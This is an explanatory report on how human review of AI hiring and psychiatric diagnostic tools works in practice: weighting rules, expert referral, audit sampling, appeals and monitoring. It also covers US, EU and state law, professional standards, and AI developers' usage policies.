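A fixed rule can combine the manager's first rating with the software's score. Suppose the shop's owners decide in advance to weight a structured interview at 60% and the software's score at 40%. An applicant who is 1.2 standard deviations above average in the interview and 0.3 below average on the software gets a total of 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The owners make offers to the applicants with the highest totals.

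The manager still supplies most of the information but can't change the weights from one applicant to the next. Of these arrangements, the fixed rule has the strongest support for hiring in the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled. Managers may dislike it, but Neumann, Niessen and Meijer found in *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie* that people are more willing to use such rules when they keep some autonomy. The owners could therefore let managers help set the weights.

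A clinic has no outcome from which to calculate weights, but it can require anyone who records a personality disorder to rate its severity and note how long the problems have lasted.

The rule needs exceptions for rare, decisive facts, such as that an applicant can't work on Saturdays. The manager could write down her reason before an exception takes effect, and the employer could later compare people hired as exceptions with other hires. But if 60% of ordinary hires and 50% of exceptions turn out well, the employer needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

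It is unclear whether requiring a written reason improves decisions. Kupfer and colleagues' third group expected to explain their choices and did no better, though this was a mild form of the requirement. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a larger trial, now under way in 181 American primary care practices. Some clinicians will see only a flag when a patient has an elevated risk of overdose, while others will also get alerts prompting them to make an active choice and justify it. The protocol contains no results.

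### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

A tool can also abstain, giving no result in doubtful cases and passing them to an expert. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the test made 100 errors. The clinic could send everyone who scores within 5 points of the cut-off to a psychiatrist.

| | Patients | Test's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the cut-off | 180 | 62 |
| Further away | 820 | 38 |

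The test is right about only 66% of the patients near the cut-off. If the psychiatrist is right about 85% of them, she makes 27 errors, and the total number of errors falls from 100 to 65. At an hour per patient, she spends 180 hours instead of the 1,000 she would need to see everyone. If she were right about fewer than 66%, her review would increase the total number of errors.

It also leaves the 38 errors further from the cut-off uncorrected. A faulty transcript can produce a wrong score far from the cut-off, so the clinic should also send an expert any case with bad audio, an unfamiliar language or a mention of self-harm.

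The expert has to act on the referral. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared two ways of warning clinicians in the neurology clinics of an American hospital. A statistical model selected the 8% of appointments in which the patient's estimated risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2%. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of these appointments when a warning popped up on the screen, and in 4% when the warning was only a note in the patient summary. The trial recorded no suicide attempts in either group over the following month, so it could not show whether pop-ups prevent suicides. Clinicians might also start dismissing pop-ups if they see too many.

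### How much reviewers can check

The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, and the software did not recommend 41.8% of them, or about 1,000. Checking these rejections at five minutes each would take one recruiter about 84 hours, more than two weeks of full-time work. A recruiter with only one day would have 29 seconds per applicant, too little for a meaningful review. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller applicant pools, in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

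Reviewers need more than time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats a nominal human reviewer as weak evidence of control unless that person also has the authority and information to correct the system. Even reviewers who have the information may not use it. In the study by Aka and colleagues, the AI interview reports contained a link to the video and transcript, but recruiters mostly did not open it.

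An employer that can't check every rejection can check a random sample. Suppose a recruiter spends about 12 hours assessing 100 rejected applications mixed with 50 recommended ones, without knowing which are which. If she finds 10 of the 100 rejected applicants suitable, the true number among all the rejections, by her standards, is probably between 55 and 175. If she also finds only 10% of the recommended applicants suitable, the tool isn't making a useful distinction between the two groups.

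The expert's judgement may be worse than the tool's. The employer could test this by inviting some randomly chosen rejected applicants to the next stage and hiring a few of them. This would also provide the missing information on how rejected applicants perform.

Samples in a clinic have to be larger because missed cases are rarer. In the example of 1,000 patients, the original test clears 820 people, 10 of whom have the disorder. A random sample of 100 of them has about a one in four chance of including none of the 10. If that happens, the clinic might wrongly conclude that the test misses nobody.

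### Corrections and appeals

The person being assessed knows some facts better than any reviewer. An employer could send an applicant the transcript of her interview and give her a few days to correct it before making a decision. If the speech recognition program wrote "I never managed a team" when she had said "I managed a team", she would notice. A patient could likewise check the dates, medicines and family history in a chatbot's summary.

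An appeal goes further, because someone reconsiders the decision. That person should not have taken part in the original decision and should judge the material before seeing the old score. The appeal has to come before the employer fills the job. If 5% of the 1,000 rejected applicants appealed and each case took half an hour, the employer would need about 25 hours per position, which is manageable.

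The correction has to reach everyone who uses the record. If a technical fault had spoiled an applicant's gameplay record at pymetrics, the vendor would have had to delete it or let her play again.

Appeals can't replace the employer's own checks. A rejected applicant who never sees her score has little basis for an appeal, and applicants who do appeal may be more confident or better informed than those who don't. An employer therefore can't infer from a low number of appeals that its tool rarely makes mistakes.

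### Monitoring, updates and suspension

Before relying on a tool, a clinic or employer can run it and record its scores without showing them to anyone, as Walsh and colleagues did with their suicide risk model before the trial. The next step is to test the reviewers and the tool together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see the evidence behind it. It also recommends recording how long they take, how often they correct the AI and how serious the remaining errors are.

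Reviewers should be assigned to these conditions at random. On the platform examined in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the AI's recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed. Differences in the results could therefore come from the jobs rather than from the AI's recommendations.

A vendor may replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name or screens. To detect such changes, the employer can keep a few hundred recorded interviews, with the interviewees' consent, and have each new version score them again. Even if the old and new scores correlate at 0.90, an employer that shortlists the top 30% would lose about a fifth of the people on the old version's shortlist.

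The average score also matters. If the average is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the cut-off is 60, an update that raises everyone's score by 2 points increases the share who pass from 16% to 21%. If scores change a lot, the old validation study no longer applies to the tool, and the employer has to repeat it.

Regular checks should continue between updates, because applicants and patients change too. Suppose a clinic has an expert reassess 100 random cases a month, and she normally finds errors in 5% of them. The clinic could investigate whenever she finds errors in ten or more. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once in three years. If the rate doubled, the clinic would have a 55% chance of noticing in any given month.

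The clinic or employer should decide in advance when to stop using the tool, because they will be tempted to make excuses once they depend on it. Reasonable conditions for stopping would include the following.

- The vendor has changed the model and nobody has rescored the reference interviews.
- The monthly check finds too many errors and nobody can explain them.
- The tool shows adverse impact for a particular job, and the employer has no evidence that its scores predict performance there.
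- The tool has failed to pass on a patient's mention of suicide.

These are recommendations, and the exact limits are a matter of judgement. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine takes a stricter position on high-risk systems in general, arguing that randomised trials should establish whether human oversight works and that nobody should introduce a system if oversight can't prevent its biases.

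An organization can suspend a tool only if someone can do its work. An employer could switch to a short questionnaire and structured interviews for fewer applicants. A clinic needs staff who still conduct first interviews regularly, and enough of them to see urgent patients until the software works properly again.

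## What law and professional standards require

Few of the precautions described so far are legally required. The rules for these tools come from employment, data protection and medical device law and from professional codes, and several changed in 2026. Some require evidence that a tool works, and many call for a person who can overrule it, but hardly any require evidence that the person's review improves decisions.

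### Evidence that a hiring test is valid

The main official text on hiring tests in the United States is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group, the Guidelines treat its use as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. They don't require every employer to validate every test.

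Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an employer can show that a test is valid with any of three kinds of study. A criterion study shows that scores correlate with job performance. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job. The Guidelines rule out content studies for tests of traits such as personality, so an employer can't defend a conscientiousness score by saying that managers obviously need to be conscientious. The Guidelines also reject a vendor's reputation and sales brochures as evidence of validity.

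The Guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include a casual interview. The area manager's review of the software's ranking therefore counts too, and the employer would have to validate it if her changes caused an adverse impact. This is the closest any hiring rule comes to requiring proof that human review works, but it applies only after a group has been adversely affected.

These provisions may soon disappear. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, declared them unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and found this far more than the statute requires. It regards selection tests as "presumptively job-related".

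The same opinion acknowledges that the Guidelines are still in effect. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive provisions in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records for such analyses, but that duty continues for now. DirectEmployers (2026) reported in June that the White House's regulatory office had just extended its approval for collecting the information.

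OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed all references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures based on a sound job analysis. An agency would probably need something like a validation study to show that a personality score meets this standard.

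Rescinding the Guidelines would change less for private employers than it seems to. The Guidelines never had the force of a statute. The EEOC itself acknowledges that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, lets it make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. National Law Review points out that an employer whose test has an adverse impact would still have to defend it in court, but would no longer have an officially accepted way to do so. Judges may continue to apply the old principles, so discarding validation records now would be a considerable risk.

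Psychology's professional standards don't depend on federal policy. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education published in 2014, treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score. Under the *Standards*, developers who score complex answers by algorithm should also document the theory and data behind the algorithm.

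In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) issued recommendations for AI-based hiring assessments. It recommends that scores predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay much the same when a person is reassessed, and be fair. The content and scoring should clearly relate to the job, and developers should document every step so that others can audit it. HireVue's competency scores come closer to meeting these recommendations than most automated personality scores do. SIOP can't enforce the recommendations, and they concern the assessment more than what a recruiter later does with it.

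### Human review under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI tools for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. Tools on the Act's high-risk list can avoid this classification if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability, so software that scores applicants' personality will almost always count as profiling.

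Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who sees only a name and a score, or who isn't allowed to change a rejection, would not meet this requirement.

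The Act requires much more than a person's presence. Developers must state how accurate the system is, but neither article requires anyone to measure how accurate the system and its reviewer are together, or sets a minimum for their combined accuracy. A well-trained recruiter with full authority could overrule good recommendations at random, and the employer might still comply with both articles.

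Employers don't yet have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. The European Parliament (2026), which passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, said the delay would allow time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

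### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers job applicants, and the medical exception is narrow. It doesn't allow employers to carry out general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. A clinic that uses such software to treat patients is much more likely to qualify.

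The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. This article therefore prohibits software that detects nervousness in an applicant's voice, but not software that detects it in a transcript. Lasting traits aren't emotions, so the ban might not cover Hickman and colleagues' models, which calculated extraversion partly from smiles and loudness without first labelling anyone happy or sad. It probably would cover a product that scores "enthusiasm" from the same features. The ban applies even if a recruiter carefully checks the result.

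### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which diagnostic tools almost inevitably use.

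Under guidelines that European data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, employers cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the person asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions.

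The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the bank could say that its employee had made the decision, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number, and the applicant would have no rights against either under Article 22.

The same reasoning could easily apply to hiring software. If employers nearly always reject the people a vendor's classifier doesn't recommend, the vendor's score may legally count as the decision, even though a recruiter signs the rejection letter. The court gave no percentage for how much reliance is too much. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 would presumably need to show that its recruiters often depart from the score for their own reasons.

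That is a test of independence, not accuracy. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study would probably have passed it, although their exceptions tended to make hiring worse. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 likewise distinguishes decisions by whether they had "meaningful human involvement", regardless of whether that involvement improved them.

Applicants can also demand an explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. Vendors may find this difficult if a language model produced the score, because the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced that score.

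### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US law on hiring tests rests largely on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that such requirements can be unlawful even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991.

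A disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts these steps but makes the second much easier for employers and the others harder for applicants. It says an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office argues that a stricter rule pushes employers to hire by race to avoid being sued, and that the Constitution forbids the government to encourage this. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because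 white firefighters had done better.

The concern has some basis, since almost any test produces some difference between groups. But the statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that tests are job-related. The office replies that its reading is needed to keep the statute constitutional.

The difference matters for a tool like pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues found that its recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions. Under the Guidelines, the employers would need a validation study for those positions. On the Justice Department's reading, the games would only have to be a reasonable or useful way to choose staff. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the games caused the adverse impact and that a fairer method would work equally well. That takes job performance data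 that employers hold and applicants lack.

The DOJ opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or take away applicants' right to sue. Title VII doesn't cover disability, so complaints like the ACLU's about Criteria's test rest on other laws. The opinion expressly sets aside age discrimination because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

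### Mobley v. Workday

That exception matters in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. Some of the applications involved an assessment or personality test. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

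In another ruling on 22 June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California law doesn't protect people elsewhere who apply for jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The law can apply because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

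These rulings settle only which claims may continue and don't establish that the software discriminated. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. SCHUFA similarly argued that the bank had made the decision. In both cases, the judges would not let a company escape responsibility merely because its customer made the final decision.

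The claim about proxies could also apply to personality scores. Illness may contribute to a high neuroticism score, just as it may lead to a gap in a résumé. If the plaintiffs win on this point, vendors would have good reason to check what their scores reveal about health, even if their tests never ask about it.

### State and city rules

States and cities have been adding rules while the federal government withdraws. The most important of these for hiring tools differ mainly in when they apply and what they require of a human reviewer.

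| Rule | Main duties | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to applicants | Not required |
| Illinois, AI Video Interview Act (2020) | Notice, explanation and consent before AI analyses a recorded interview | Not required, but employers that rely on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race |
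| Illinois, Human Rights Act as amended (January 2026) | Notice, and no AI use that has a discriminatory effect | Not required |
| California, civil rights regulations (October 2025) | No discriminatory use of automated systems, four years of records | Not required |
| California, privacy regulations (hiring duties from January 2027) | Notice, access to information, a right to opt out | Meaningful human involvement takes a tool outside the rules |
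| Colorado, automated decisions law (January 2027) | Notice, reasons for an adverse decision, correction of data | Available after an adverse decision |

The audit New York City requires must report impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 can still be legal under this law, provided the employer publishes the figure. The audit does not have to examine disability or age, or whether the scores predict anything. It may also pool data from several employers, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs.

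The law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several may therefore decide it needs no audit. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

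California's civil rights regulations explicitly cover computer-based assessments that use questions, puzzles or games to measure an applicant's personality traits, attitude or "cultural fit". Under these rules, a game or puzzle likely to elicit information about a disability may count as a medical inquiry. The regulations are clearer on this point than the *Karraker* ruling. An employer's bias testing, and the quality of that testing, can count in its defence.

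California's privacy regulations count human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets these requirements, the employer must normally let applicants opt out of the tool. The employer may refuse if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception gives employers a better incentive than most laws do to have evidence that their tools work.

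Bills that would require a human decision have been less successful in California. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Senator Jerry McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. As introduced, it also focused mainly on existing workers, so it offered less protection to job applicants.

Colorado's original AI law of 2024 would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess each tool's impact. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with the narrower law in the table. The new law gives rejected applicants a chance for human review but sets no standard for how accurate that review must be.

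Employers that want to check their tools for bias need data on sensitive characteristics, which European law in particular makes hard to collect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes in the Digital Omnibus include a wider legal basis for such checks. This might eventually make it easier to check for bias against disabled people, where the lack of data is worst.

### Diagnostic software

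Whether software falls under medical device law depends on its intended use. If a developer intends it to diagnose a disease, it generally counts as a medical device, and the developer has to supply evidence before selling it. The program that returned a probable diagnosis for the man in the clinic would count, but a Big Five questionnaire for self-reflection doesn't.

The United States exempts some software that supports clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must give its recommendations to a health professional rather than the patient, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each one. This review is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software. A program that reads a psychiatrist's notes and lists possible diagnoses with the evidence for each might qualify, but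 one that infers depression from the sound of a voice would not, because it analyses a signal.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician *could* check the reasoning. The developer doesn't have to show that busy clinicians actually check it or catch mistakes, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many won't.

Software outside the exemption must meet a stricter standard. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised a program by the company Cognoa that helps doctors diagnose autism in young children. It combines answers from parents and doctors with ratings of home videos. In a study of 425 children, it gave a result for only about a third. Specialists also assessed the children independently, and their diagnoses matched about 81% of the program's positive results and 98% of its negative ones.

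This evidence is much better than any that exists for AI diagnosis of personality disorder, but it concerns the program's accuracy, not that of a family doctor using it. In 2021 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles that recommend focusing on the performance of the "human-AI team", which is what should be measured, but following them is not a condition for approval.

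In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis usually belongs to a class of medical device that an independent body must assess, and its maker must supply clinical evidence. Such software will also count as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14's rules on oversight will apply to it, but generally not until August 2028.

Since August 2025, an Illinois law has prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, holding therapeutic conversations with clients, or detecting their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The law defines therapy to include diagnosis, so a clinic in Illinois probably could not let a chatbot interview a patient and return a diagnosis. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The law requires a professional's approval regardless of how well professionals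 review the plans, and it would apply even to a program that had outperformed professionals in a trial.

### Professional duties of clinicians

The American Psychological Association's ethics code makes psychologists responsible for interpreting and using a test properly even when a computer scores it. They must choose scoring services based on evidence that the program is valid, and use instruments whose validity and reliability have been established for the kind of person they are assessing. If no such evidence exists, they must describe the limits of their results. A psychologist who used a language model to assess personality disorders from a patient's life story would have very little evidence of validity or reliability.

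In its 2025 guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to examine a tool for accuracy and possible bias, tell patients about it, and make the final decision themselves. The American Psychiatric Association took a similar position in a 2024 statement. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it holds that such tools should support clinicians rather than replace them.

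These texts make a named professional responsible for each decision, so the patient at least knows whom to complain to. The associations also ask that professional to look for evidence about the tool, but neither asks its members to check whether their own corrections make the tool's results more accurate. Few members could check this alone.

### The AI developers' own rules

An employer or clinic that builds a tool on a general language model must also accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and medical decisions, without human review. They also prohibit medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Another rule, with wording similar to the AI Act's, prohibits inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

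Google's policy on prohibited uses bars automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment and health care. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a professional qualified in the field to review the output before it becomes final in high-risk uses aimed at consumers, including hiring tools and medical diagnosis. The customer also has to disclose that AI was involved.

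A shop chain that used a language model to score applicants and automatically reject the lowest third would break all three developers' rules, wherever it was based. But these rules are contracts between a developer and its customer, so a rejected applicant can't easily enforce them, and she may not know which model scored her. Developers may also struggle to tell whether a request concerns a real applicant or an invented transcript. None of the three policies defines how thorough the human review must be, so a recruiter with 29 seconds per applicant might satisfy them.
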